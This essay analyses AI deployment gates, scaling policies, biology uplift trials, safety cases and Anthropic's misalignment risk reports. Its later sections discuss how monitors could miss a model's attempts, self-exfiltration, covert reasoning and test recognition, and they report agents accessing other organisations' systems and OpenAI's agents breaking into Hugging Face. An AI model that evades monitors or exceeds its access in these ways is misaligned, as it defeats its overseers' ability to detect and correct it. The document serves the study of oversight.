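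Progress may be slower for small training runs. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many new methods help large runs much more than small ones. In an example with invented numbers, a method makes a run of 10²⁵ operations four times as efficient but makes a run of 10²⁰ only 10% more efficient. If most discoveries are like this, a strict limit will last longer than the table suggests, because people who obey it can't benefit fully from these discoveries.

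Kaplan's figures prompted a similar discussion on the forum LessWrong, where backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called them "really bad news" for international agreements that rely on monitoring compute. One such proposal, Plan A, would let researchers publish new algorithms on the assumption that inspectors were monitoring every computing cluster large enough to exploit them. If leading models need less computation than expected, a secret project could use a smaller, unmonitored cluster. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, replied that this depends on how much compute dangerous abilities require. He guessed that Anthropic's most capable models had used about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and that someone using the newest methods would still need about 10²⁶ to match the first of them. If he is right, a limit of 10²⁴ operations still leaves a wide margin, but a limit of 10²⁶ leaves almost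 none.

The pessimistic assumption is more than a bare possibility, because people have measured rapid algorithmic progress for years, but that doesn't show that progress will continue until 10²⁴ operations are enough for a superintelligence. If the drafters treated every such possibility as decisive, they could not stop at 10²⁴, since nobody has shown that 10²³ or 10²² is safe. They chose to ban training above one threshold and only monitor it above a lower one, which suggests that they think smaller runs are less likely to produce a superintelligence. They should say how much less likely, because the choice between banning and monitoring depends on it.

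The 10²⁴ threshold would be a terrible screening test for dangerous models. Dozens of models have crossed it without causing a catastrophe, so a typical model above it is probably safe. The drafters could answer that the ban is not aimed at typical models. Developers learn from each larger model how to build the next, and governments may not be able to tell in advance which one will be the first they can't control. This is a serious argument for stopping early, but it relies on two claims about likelihood: that continued development will probably lead to such a model, and that there will probably be no usable warning before it does. A government that accepts both claims has a reason to support the ban, even though most of the models it forbids would have been harmless. A government that accepts the first but doubts the second would do better to require reports and tests above a low compute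 threshold, and keep the power to stop training if they reveal something alarming.

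## Should a model be held back until danger is shown or until danger is ruled out?

Once officials have used a compute threshold to pick models for testing, they still have to decide what to do with the results. Some tests will show that a model is dangerous or that it is safe, but many will be inconclusive. A deployment gate therefore needs a burden of proof, a rule for deciding which side loses when the evidence doesn't settle the question. In a criminal trial the prosecution loses and the defendant goes free, while in drug approval the company loses and the drug stays off the market.

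Suppose a regulator tests 100 models, of which 10 are dangerous. The tests expose 3 of the dangerous models and clear 30 of the safe ones. The results are inconclusive for the other 67, which include the remaining 7 dangerous models. Those 67 all go on sale if the regulator has to prove danger, but are all held back if developers have to rule it out.

With the values in the regulator's table, releasing the 67 models is worth −10,000 in total, while holding them for further tests is worth 50,500. About 10% of them are dangerous, far above the 1.04% above which holding is better than releasing. So developers should bear the burden of proof if the regulator responds by holding a model. Holding is also better than banning all 67, as it was for the models that the compute threshold flagged.

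A gate also needs a standard of proof, which sets how strong the evidence must be. The standard may require a developer to answer a probability argument by showing that harm is unlikely, or to answer a possibility argument by excluding every conceivable route to harm, which no developer could do.

### Anthropic's if-then commitments

In an if-then commitment, a developer promises to adopt certain safeguards if a model reaches a certain level of ability. People who disagree about how soon a danger will arrive can still agree on such a promise, since someone who thinks the danger is far off expects that the safeguards won't be required for a long time.

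Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of these commitments, in September 2023. Holden Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says that he and METR had developed the basic idea that year. He later joined Anthropic and led the work on the policy's third version.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) set capability thresholds. A model crossed one if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It crossed another if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic.

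To keep a model under ordinary safeguards, Anthropic had to show that the model was far enough below these thresholds. Staff had to identify the most likely forms of misuse and find strong evidence that the model lacked the skills for them. They had to test it without its safety training, which might hide what it could do, and forecast whether later improvements would change the result. If they could not make this case, Anthropic would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold" and apply stronger safeguards, known as ASL-3. If it could not provide these or an adequate substitute, it would withdraw the model or delete its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It also promised to pause training equally capable models until its security was good enough.

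Anthropic thus took on the burden of proof, but it only had to show that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances" in ways of improving finished models. Its chief executive and another senior officer decided whether the evidence was sufficient. A burden of proof protects outsiders much less if the company that bears it also judges the evidence.

### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic first used the rule in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards and said it had "not yet determined" whether the model needed them. The company said this let it test and improve the safeguards before they became necessary, and that it might remove them if the model proved to be below the threshold.

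One of its tests shows why the answer was unclear. Participants had two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and experts graded the plans. According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), people with only the internet scored 25% on average, and people who could also use Claude Opus 4 scored 63%, about 2.5 times as high. Anthropic had set its threshold at 2.8 times, or a score of 70%. The average was below that, but the margin of error was 13 points, so the true figure could have been above it. Every plan also contained mistakes serious enough to make it fail.

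The result was clearer for Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model. People who used it scored 42%, plus or minus 11 points, so even the top of the range was well below 70%. Anthropic kept that model under ordinary safeguards.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards instead of holding it back. It added filters that scan requests and answers and block a narrow class of information about weapons, along with more than 100 security controls to stop people from stealing the weights. The filters needed some extra computation and occasionally blocked harmless questions, but most customers could use the model much as before.

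Anthropic also made its security standard a little easier to meet that month. Version 2.2 of the policy, which took effect on 14 May, no longer required ASL-3 security to prevent theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic (2026) calls this a minor revision, but it shows that a company that sets its own requirements can also lower them.

### The grey zone

Nine months later, Anthropic still did not know whether its models had crossed the weapons threshold. On 10 February 2026, it said that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the research threshold, but that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it would like.

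Anthropic had been running out of easy ways to show that its models fell below the research threshold. Under version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it could do so by showing that a model was unable to do a wide range of programming tasks that take people two to eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 could do many tasks that take a specialist hours, though not reliably. Once a model passes such a test, the test can no longer show that the model is far from replacing a researcher, even though it may be.

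Biology tests had the same problem. The research group Epoch AI found that the public benchmarks developers use to assess biological risk quickly become too easy for new models, and that nobody is sure what high scores mean for real-world danger. Version 3.0 of the policy followed on 24 February, and Anthropic (2026) attributed the rewrite partly to a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but those tests were not enough to show that the risk was high.

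Karnofsky expects a long period in which developers can't prove that their models are safe and nobody can yet prove that they are dangerous. He calls this the "grey zone" and thinks it may be vast. He had once imagined a single line that models would cross early enough for companies to prevent serious harm and late enough for the evidence to persuade governments to act, but he now thinks this was a mistake.

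### The biology trial

Karnofsky mentions an unnamed "well-resourced randomized controlled trial" that had not settled the matter, and says its results were forthcoming. Six days earlier, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) had reported a trial that closely fits his description, the largest study so far of whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work.

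The researchers recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without their safety filters. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone with a harmless virus on five tasks that resemble the steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was how many participants completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

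| Result | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---:|---:|
| Participants | 77 | 76 |
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 (5.2%) | 5 (6.6%) |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference in the table was statistically significant. The AI group did slightly better on four of the five tasks and usually got further before failing. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI might therefore have hindered people slightly or helped them considerably.

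The trial was less informative than its organisers had hoped because so few people finished. They had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, they would have had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial did not prove danger. It would satisfy an official who requires proof of safety only if making such work 2.6 times as likely to succeed would be harmless, because it did not rule out an increase that large.

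Results from tests on computers are more worrying. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised beginners' accuracy on biology questions from about 5% to over 17%. The laboratory results suggest that much of this advantage disappears when people have to handle cells and chemicals. Participants in both groups of the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

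Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, warn against relying on this gap between knowledge and practical skill. They describe a Norwegian ultranationalist who taught himself difficult chemical syntheses and built a bomb. His case shows that a determined amateur can sometimes succeed without an expert teacher, but not how often. The trial doesn't establish how often either, because its participants were mostly students who lacked a terrorist's motivation but had a fully equipped laboratory, which a terrorist might not have.

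The trial's results were also out of date when they were published. One of its authors, writing for METR (2026), notes that developers launched four leading models during the trial. It cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. A company that held back every model for a trial like this would release each one long after its rivals had released better ones.

### Why Anthropic dropped the implied pause

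Many readers took the earlier policy as a promise that Anthropic would stop developing AI, by itself if necessary, whenever it could not keep the risks low. Version 3.0 dropped this implication. Anthropic now lists the safeguards it plans to adopt whatever others do, and separately recommends stricter ones for the whole industry. It also publishes nonbinding safety goals and regular reports on how much risk its models pose.

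One reason Karnofsky gives for the change is that the next thresholds would probably have required Anthropic to protect its models from the best government hackers. Its leaders thought models might reach those thresholds within two years, and Karnofsky saw no way to build such defences in time without something close to a pause, perhaps for years. Anthropic cites a RAND report that calls security at the highest level "currently not possible".

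He also thinks a pause by one company would achieve little, partly because some rivals are not far behind and would see it as an opportunity. In the grey zone, Anthropic could not prove that its models were dangerous, so he expects people would dismiss the warning as "crying wolf". He adds that a company in the lead is better placed to propose that everyone slow down than one that has already stopped. He still thinks a unilateral pause could be right in some circumstances, but does not trust anyone to define them in advance.

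Karnofsky's most interesting reason is that requiring Anthropic to stop if it declared that a model had crossed a threshold gave its staff a strong incentive to find that the model had not. He does not think they made unreasonable decisions, but he says the pressure was enormous. This is a weakness in gates that put the burden of proof on developers and then let them judge the evidence. One way to reduce the pressure is to drop the requirement to stop. Another is to keep it and have someone else judge the evidence, which Anthropic has begun to try by letting outsiders review some of its risk reports.

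One critic, commenting on Karnofsky's post, regards the new version of the policy as "a meaningful breaking of a promise", even though the old text allowed revisions. The critic says Anthropic employees had told them more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, just as Odysseus had himself tied to the mast so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. The critic had also warned for years that Anthropic could not protect its models from government hackers, and says employees dismissed the warning. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

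Karnofsky and the commenter agree that the old commitments were unrealistic but disagree about what outsiders should conclude. Karnofsky wants people to judge each revision on its merits. However, an if-then commitment is useful to outsiders mainly because it lets them predict what the company will do when the promise becomes hard to keep. If the company can revise the promise at that point, outsiders have learned only what it intended when the promise was easy to keep. Governments that want a dependable restriction will therefore have to put it into law, and Karnofsky says that "we can't leave this up to the companies".

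A law that can block a model's release also needs a burden of proof. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports on a confidential draft law from Anthropic that would block models only if they threatened harm above the limits in California's SB 53. Those limits set how much harm is enough, but not how likely it must be or whether a model can go on sale if nobody can tell. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the risk of losing control depends partly on whether developers are willing, or required, to hold a model back "when something looks wrong". That standard requires less than proof of danger, but it still requires a warning sign, and a model can be dangerous without showing one.

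Anthropic has since declared a threshold met before any model had reached it. The threshold is met when AI-assisted research doubles the pace at which AI improves. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic made the declaration in a filing on 10 November, based on its overall progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true. The declaration somewhat supports Karnofsky's view that companies will be franker if frankness does not force them to stop. But the filing was a prospectus for investors, and a company selling shares has other reasons to disclose risks.

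### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Within months of Anthropic's first policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks. OpenAI's framework has a "High" level for models that could give beginners meaningful help creating known biological or chemical threats. In July 2025 OpenAI applied this level to ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks, and added the corresponding safeguards. OpenAI said it was acting as a precaution and had no definitive evidence that the system could give such help. It did the same with its GPT-5 reasoning model in August.

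OpenAI thus resolved the doubt much as Anthropic had with Claude Opus 4. But under its April 2025 framework, the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed and publicly announce the adjustment.

Google DeepMind's framework defines "critical capability levels" at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. The company sets alert thresholds below these levels to warn its testers when a model is approaching one. In August 2025 it reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the alert threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. This meant that more testing and preparation were due, not that the model had reached the critical level. Under the version of the framework published in September 2025, the company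 reviews a safety case before it releases a model that has reached a critical level.

An early alarm gives the company time to prepare if progress is not too fast. If the alarm is at 60 points on some test, the critical level is at 80, and each new model scores 10 points more than the last, the company gets two models' notice. But if a new training method adds 30 points at once, a model that scores 55 could be followed by one that scores 85, and the company would get no notice. The alarm also doesn't settle what to do with a model that scores 75 if the test is accurate only to within 10 points, so the company still needs a burden of proof for that case.

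### When is "not ruled out" a good enough reason?

The answer depends on what the developer has to do as a result. The table adds two hypothetical responses to the regulator's choice between releasing a model and holding it for tests. One of them, a pause, prevents less harm than holding the model does, because rivals would carry on and might build something equally dangerous.

| Response | Given up if the model is safe | Saved if the model is dangerous | Break-even probability |
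|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Release with filters on a narrow class of requests | 20 | 7,980 | 0.25% |
| Hold for tests | 100 | 9,500 | 1.04% |
| Stop all training for a year | 1,000 | 4,000 | 20% |

In the example of 100 models, about 10% of those with inconclusive results were dangerous, which is enough to justify filters or further tests but not a one-company pause. Anthropic's choices fit this pattern. It accepted "not ruled out" as a reason to add filters, which were a fairly small burden, but stopped accepting it as a reason to pause alone, which would have been a very large one. Someone who thinks a pause would persuade rivals to stop too should put the savings in the last row much higher, and might reasonably conclude that a pause is justified.

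The filters also have to work. If they prevented only a tenth of the harm, their break-even probability would rise from 0.25% to 2%. Karnofsky's critic estimates that people can get around the safeguards on practically any model in about ten hours, which is very little for someone who plans to spend months on a weapon. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that it knew of no publicly available method for reliably defeating its filters across the whole subject, although fixing the weaknesses that hired testers found had taken longer than it hoped. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026 the filters did not run on the platforms where about 50,000 people rated the models' answers.

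Even a weak suspicion of danger can justify a substantial safeguard, because missing a real danger could be extremely expensive. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* reports that forecasters expected a human-caused outbreak to be about twice as likely if a future trial found that AI made beginners five times as successful at lab work. By one estimate, Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. If we assume, purely for illustration, that the yearly chance of people causing an equally costly outbreak is 1 in 1,000, doubling it adds $16 billion a year to the expected loss. Someone who sees only a 1 in 20 chance that AI helps beginners that much should still value filters that remove half of the added danger at $400 million a year.

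The case is different if the safeguard would block a lot of useful work. Anthropic also worries about well-funded teams using AI to design new biological weapons, and says it is not sure how large this risk is. It has not extended its strongest filters to everything such a team might ask, because many of the same questions come up in medical research. It could not confidently rule out the danger, but it decided by weighing benefits against harms, and it doubts that any way of making the risk very low would benefit society overall. It could block less of this research by exempting researchers it has checked, as it already does with its existing filters. One life sciences company can have up to 10,000 exemptions.

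Holding a model back until danger is ruled out is a temporary restriction only if some test could rule it out. In the example, the tests cleared 30 models. If the tests became so easy that every model looked potentially dangerous, they would clear none, and the regulator would have to hold all 100. More tests of the same kind would not help a regulator who was waiting for a negative result. If the response is cheap, it makes sense to apply it to every model of similar ability and stop paying for the tests. Anthropic does roughly this with its filters. It requires them on any model at least as capable as Claude Opus 4 and saves its expensive trials for weaker models, which might still be cleared.

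Advocates of a pause or a ban should say what result would end it. This is possible for some dangers. In one of Anthropic's trials, biologists with doctorates used AI to write instructions for reconstructing a difficult virus. Anthropic had decided that it could rule out the danger if the instructions averaged at least 1.8 critical errors, and they averaged 5.6. A more capable model might have failed that test. An advocate who cannot describe any such test is asking for a permanent ban, and needs to show that danger is likely enough to justify one.

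A developer can also respond to doubt by releasing a model and watching it closely. The trial author who wrote for METR suggests running large trials about every six months and relying on quicker tests in between. If a trial shows a model is more dangerous than expected, the developer can strengthen its filters. Filters take months to build, so developers would have to start building them before any trial showed a need for them. Releasing a model and strengthening its filters later works only if the model stays on the developer's own computers, so an inconclusive result is a much better reason to delay an open-weight release than a closed one.

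## Can a safety case show that disaster is impossible, or only that it is unlikely?

A developer who has to rule out danger before releasing a model needs a safety case, an argument that is supposed to connect test results to the claim that the model is safe enough to use. Nuclear engineers have made similar arguments since the 1950s, and they first tried to show that no realistic accident could get out of control.

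### From credible accidents to probabilities

In the 1950s and 1960s, American regulators judged a reactor by its "maximum credible accident", the worst accident that experts thought could realistically happen. For water-cooled reactors this was usually a sudden break in the largest cooling pipe. Designers had to show that the emergency cooling and the containment building would cope, even if an important safety component failed at the same time. They did not have to estimate how likely the break was, or plan for the reactor vessel bursting, because experts considered a burst incredible.

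This was a possibility argument that set a threshold of plausibility and applied a strict rule to every accident above it. It gave engineers and inspectors a definite standard to build to and check against. But a plant that can survive one enormous failure may not survive several small ones. In March 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama set fire to some insulation while using a candle to look for air leaks. Nobody had counted a fire started this way among the credible accidents. The fire damaged about 1,600 cables and knocked out much of the emergency cooling for one reactor.

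Later that year, the MIT engineer Norman Rasmussen and his team published the *Reactor Safety Study*, also known as WASH-1400. They drew event trees, which follow an initial fault through each safety system that might work or fail, and fault trees, which trace a system's failure back to particular parts and people. They multiplied the probabilities along each branch, then added up the branches that ended in a melted core. The total was about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. Small leaks and human error contributed more to it than the large pipe break that designers had focused on.

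Multiplying failure probabilities can give a badly wrong result. Suppose a reactor has two emergency pumps, and each has a 1 in 100 chance of failing when needed. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail 1 time in 10,000. But if there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fire that destroys both, the chance of losing both pumps is about 11 in 10,000. An analyst who left out the fire would underestimate the risk by a factor of about eleven, even with accurate failure rates for each pump.

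In 1978 a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis reviewed the study for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The group found the method sound and recommended using it more, but said that Rasmussen's team had greatly understated the margins of error. It could not tell whether the estimated chance of a core melting was too high or too low. In January 1979 the commission announced that it no longer considered the study's overall risk figure reliable. Two months later a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the core melted. The accident was a small leak made worse by human error, which Rasmussen's team had warned about.

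In 1995 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted a policy of using probabilistic analysis more widely to complement its older fixed requirements. This makes sense because the two approaches tend to miss different things. Probabilistic analysis finds combinations of small faults that a list of credible accidents leaves out, while a fixed requirement, such as a strong containment building, still protects people if the analyst has overlooked a hazard such as fire.

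Both kinds of safety case can miss the same danger. The owner of the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan had prepared for a tsunami of less than six metres. In 2011, one of about fourteen metres flooded the backup generators, and three cores melted. By then the world's commercial reactors had run for about 14,000 reactor-years. Rasmussen's team had estimated one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, which implies fewer than one in that time, but there had been at least five. The team had studied only two American plants, so this is not a fair test of their work, but it is a good reason not to apply their estimate to other reactors.

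### Arguing that a model cannot do it

An AI safety case makes a main claim about a particular system in a particular use, and supports it with smaller claims that are backed by evidence. It also lists the assumptions the argument depends on. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) sorts the possible arguments into four kinds. A developer can argue that its model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that safeguards would stop it, that it would not try, or that trustworthy AI advisers consider it safe.

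Suppose a company wants a model to write code on its internal network, and has to show that the model won't copy itself to outside computers. If the company can show that the model lacks the necessary skills, it doesn't matter whether the model would try to escape or whether anyone is watching. If the model may have the skills, the company can argue from safeguards instead, by estimating how often the model would escape despite them. If there is a 1 in 100 chance that the model will try this year, and monitors miss 1 attempt in 20, the chance of an escape is 1 in 2,000. This calculation has the same weakness as the one for the two pumps. A model that can choose when to try will do so when the monitors are at their worst, so they may miss far more than 1 attempt in 20.

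An inability argument claims that a model with particular tools cannot do a particular harmful thing. Because this is a claim about possibility, it is the only one of the four arguments that directly answers the objection that disaster has not been ruled out. Testing can refute the claim with a single success but can never quite prove it, since the testers may have given the model poor instructions or too little time. In practice, "cannot" means that the model failed at everything the testers tried, preferably by a wide margin. If the margin is wide enough, the safety case doesn't need a probability. For example, a safety case for a spelling checker could rest entirely on its inability to take over a company's network.

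For the best models, the margin has been disappearing. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to establish quickly what the model could not do. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model METR had tested before could solve, and METR could not use the tasks to set an upper limit on its abilities. METR still thought the model was "likely unable" to automate long research projects fully and reliably, because it had seen Mythos 5 misread subtle instructions and choose poor measures of success, and because the results looked like ordinary progress from earlier models. This judgement is sensible, but it is already a claim about probability.

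A claim that a model cannot do something can also be true but too weak to support what a developer infers from it. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily do the jobs of its entry-level researchers. It concluded that there was very low catastrophic risk from that model, or any less capable one, automating research in any field. In May, METR (2026) found in a review that Anthropic had not adequately supported this conclusion. METR explained that most of the relevant tests had become too easy, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. Even if the staff were right, a model that cannot replace any one researcher might still make all of them much faster.

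### How much do clean tests prove?

Suppose testers run a model 300 times and it never misbehaves. If it misbehaved in 1% of runs, the chance of 300 clean runs would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 1%, but not that it is below 0.1%. In general, the 95% upper limit after n clean runs is about 3/n. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, the testers would need about three million clean runs.

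A 1% limit also applies to each run, so if people run a popular model a million times a day, the limit allows for 10,000 failures a day.

The formula is valid only if the trials are independent and testers notice every failure. If the 300 runs are 30 situations repeated ten times each, and the model always does the same thing in the same situation, there are only 30 independent trials and the limit rises to about 10%. If the testers notice only half of the failures, the limit doubles. A model that can recognise a test may behave well in all 300 runs and badly afterwards, in which case the limit does not apply to ordinary use.

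A search for incidents can miss some of them, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows. It concerns tests in which Claude gained access to other organisations' systems. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup mistake had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model did) and found three incidents. It later found a fourth in a set of transcripts it had overlooked.

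The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. By the 3/n rule, incidents worse than those four should occur in fewer than about 1 in 160 million transcripts. However, Claude reviewed only the 9.2 million transcripts that an automated filter picked out, so the limit holds only if neither the filter nor Claude missed anything, and if future work resembles the mixture of tests and training in the sample. If Anthropic gives a new model more freedom, the old transcripts are much weaker evidence.

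### The chance that the argument is wrong

More tests don't correct a mistake in the reasoning. In *Probing the Improbable* (2010), Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg pointed out that when scientists calculate a tiny risk, the chance that their argument is flawed may be much larger than the risk itself. They wrote the true probability as a sum:

P(disaster) = P(disaster if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

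Suppose the scientists calculate that the risk of disaster is one in a billion, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that their argument is flawed, and if it is, the risk is one in a thousand. The possibility of a flaw then adds one in a million to the total risk, which is a thousand times what they calculated. Even if they refined their calculation and got one in a trillion, the total would still be about one in a million.

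Physicists made this kind of mistake before the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954. They assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would hardly react, an error that checking their arithmetic would not have revealed. Because of it, they expected an explosion of about 6 megatons and got 15.

Assuming that only one in a thousand AI safety cases is flawed would be optimistic, since the field is young and has few past cases to learn from. If the chance of a flaw is 1 in 10 and the risk of disaster if there is one is 1 in 100, then the overall risk is at least 1 in 1,000, whatever the developer calculates. This could still be low enough for the regulator in the earlier examples, whose break-even probability was 1.04%. But if the potential harm were ten times as great, the break-even probability would fall to about 0.1%, and the regulator could not confidently release any model based on such an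 argument.

The correction is hard to apply because, if the argument is flawed, nobody has a sound argument from which to estimate the remaining risk. A determined critic could then choose a figure high enough to condemn anything. Ord and his co-authors are more convincing when they use the formula to show how little a very small probability estimate means by itself.

Adding a second, independent argument helps far more than making the first more precise. If two arguments each show a risk of one in a billion, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, both are flawed only one time in a million. If disaster has a one-in-a-thousand chance when both are flawed, the overall risk is about two in a billion. A nuclear plant's containment building provides a second argument of this kind, because it still works if the engineers were wrong about the pumps. AI developers also use several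 safeguards, but their arguments for them may share an assumption, and one mistake can then invalidate all the arguments.

### How Anthropic divides up the risk

Anthropic does not claim in its public assessments that its models meet a numerical safety standard. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) explain that they avoided the term "safety case" because it might suggest that they were arguing for a predetermined level of risk. They called the document a risk report because they wanted to describe the risk as it stood. Anthropic has published such reports regularly since it rewrote its scaling policy in February 2026.

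Choosing which threats to cover still involves judging what is possible. In February, Anthropic said it covered sabotage by its own models because the harm could be among the largest it worries about, and because that harm was "at least plausible" if the models were about as able as Anthropic's own research scientists. The likelihood of the harm would depend partly on whether the models had dangerous goals and how closely people monitored them.

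The August report covers models that Anthropic had on 15 July. The most capable were Mythos 5 and an unreleased system called Model 2. The report's most formal part concerns misalignment. Anthropic counts a process inside a model as misaligned if it could affect what the model does and a reasonable person who fully understood the process would find it clearly objectionable, even when the model's answer looks harmless.

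Anthropic defines the risk as the expected catastrophic harm that remains after its safeguards have done their work, and divides this into three parts:

- **Covered risk** comes from misalignment that arises by itself and does harm in one of eight listed ways, such as undermining safety research, copying itself to outside computers or distorting the decisions of a major government.
- **Uncovered risk** also comes from misalignment that arises by itself, but does harm in a way that is not on the list.
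- **Deliberately engineered risk** comes from misalignment that a person or another AI has put there on purpose.

It then sorts covered risk into kinds by whether anyone has reason to think the misalignment exists and whether it would appear in many situations or only particular ones. For each kind, it multiplies the chance that the misalignment exists, the harm it would do, and the share of that harm the safeguards would fail to prevent.

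| Kind of misalignment | Chance that it exists | Harm if it exists | Share of harm not prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High | Low | Low |
| Unknown, severe, in many situations | Very low | Not rated | Somewhat low |
| Unknown, severe, in particular situations | Low (combined with harm) | Low (combined with chance) | Low |

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz goes through the report claim by claim and calls its division of the risk an accounting identity. The division is true by definition, so it provides no evidence that the risk is low, but it helps critics say exactly what they dispute. Nobody can multiply the words in the table without first giving them numbers. If "low" means 1 in 10, the product of two lows is 1 in 100, while if it means 1 in 100, the product is 1 in 10,000.

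The share of harm that safeguards would prevent also depends on why the misalignment is unknown. Anthropic thinks safeguards would be somewhat likely to prevent the harm from hidden misalignment that affects a model in many situations. Mowshowitz disagrees, because if such misalignment exists, Anthropic has already failed to detect it. Suppose safeguards normally prevent 80% of the harm, but only 10% when the monitoring has already failed. Then 90% of the harm remains instead of 20%, so using the normal figure would understate this part of the risk by a factor of 4.5.

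Anthropic's main argument from safeguards is that a model would need many attempts to do serious damage, that many of these would be monitored, and that one detection would be enough to start fixing the problem. If monitors have a 10% chance of catching each attempt, they have a 96% chance of catching at least one of 30, but only a 10% chance of catching a model that needs a single attempt. If the model uses a method the monitors can't detect, they may miss all 30. Anthropic therefore argues separately about harms it could not reverse, such as a model copying itself to outside computers. Mowshowitz remains unconvinced that the company could reliably stop a future model from doing so.

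To show that uncovered risk is low, Anthropic argues that it has thought carefully about how misalignment could cause harm and that the eight pathways it lists are enough. This argument faces the problem of unlisted outcomes. Mowshowitz compares the list to a test set in machine learning, which is informative only if the developer didn't prepare for its particular questions. Anthropic chose the eight pathways and then built defences against them, so its success on those eight is weak evidence about how it would handle a ninth. He also thinks the list assumes too much malicious intent. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, most of the damage was a by-product of what they were trying to do, and he expects that kind of harm to matter more than intentional sabotage.

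Anthropic rates the risk of someone deliberately engineering a dangerous tendency as low, arguing that it would be hard to do undetected and that few people would have a motive. Mowshowitz observes that this determines the overall rating, because the total risk cannot be lower than one of its parts.

Anthropic's separate claims would make covered risk "very low", but the company gave it the higher rating of "low" because of its uncertainty. This is an informal version of the correction that Ord and his co-authors proposed, because Anthropic allowed for the chance that its own argument was wrong but did not estimate that chance. The overall rating for misalignment in the previous report was "very low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

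### What if the models can hide?

Much of the argument depends on the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to plan and act against the people overseeing them without leaving signs that those people would notice. Anthropic found that its models are poor at reasoning without writing the steps down, keeping incriminating thoughts out of what they write, disguising what they do, and misbehaving only when they would get away with it.

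The claim about covert capabilities matters because Anthropic uses the absence of serious misalignment in its records as evidence that there is none. Suppose you initially put the chance that a model has some dangerous tendency at 10%. If monitoring would reveal such a tendency 95% of the time, a clean record cuts the chance to about 0.6%. If the model can hide the tendency well enough that monitoring would reveal it only 20% of the time, a clean record cuts the chance only to about 8%. Anthropic accepts that if the claim is false, many of its other claims fail as well.

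This makes a long probability argument depend on an inability argument that is unusually hard to test. If a model tries a coding test and fails, it probably can't write the code. But a model that fails a concealment test may be hiding the skill or may lack it. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's claim is probably true for now, but notes that the evidence comes from evaluations, which a model with strong covert abilities might recognise.

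The best reason to doubt that a model could suddenly deceive every test is the comparison with earlier models. Anthropic trained them in similar ways and they were worse at nearly everything, so such an ability would be surprising. Anthropic also deliberately trained some models to be misaligned and found the misalignment easy to spot. But it lists sudden changes in ability among the limitations of its assessment, along with the possibility that models recognise tests more often than it believes. It also says the attack on Hugging Face made it less confident that those experiments show what accidental misalignment would look like.

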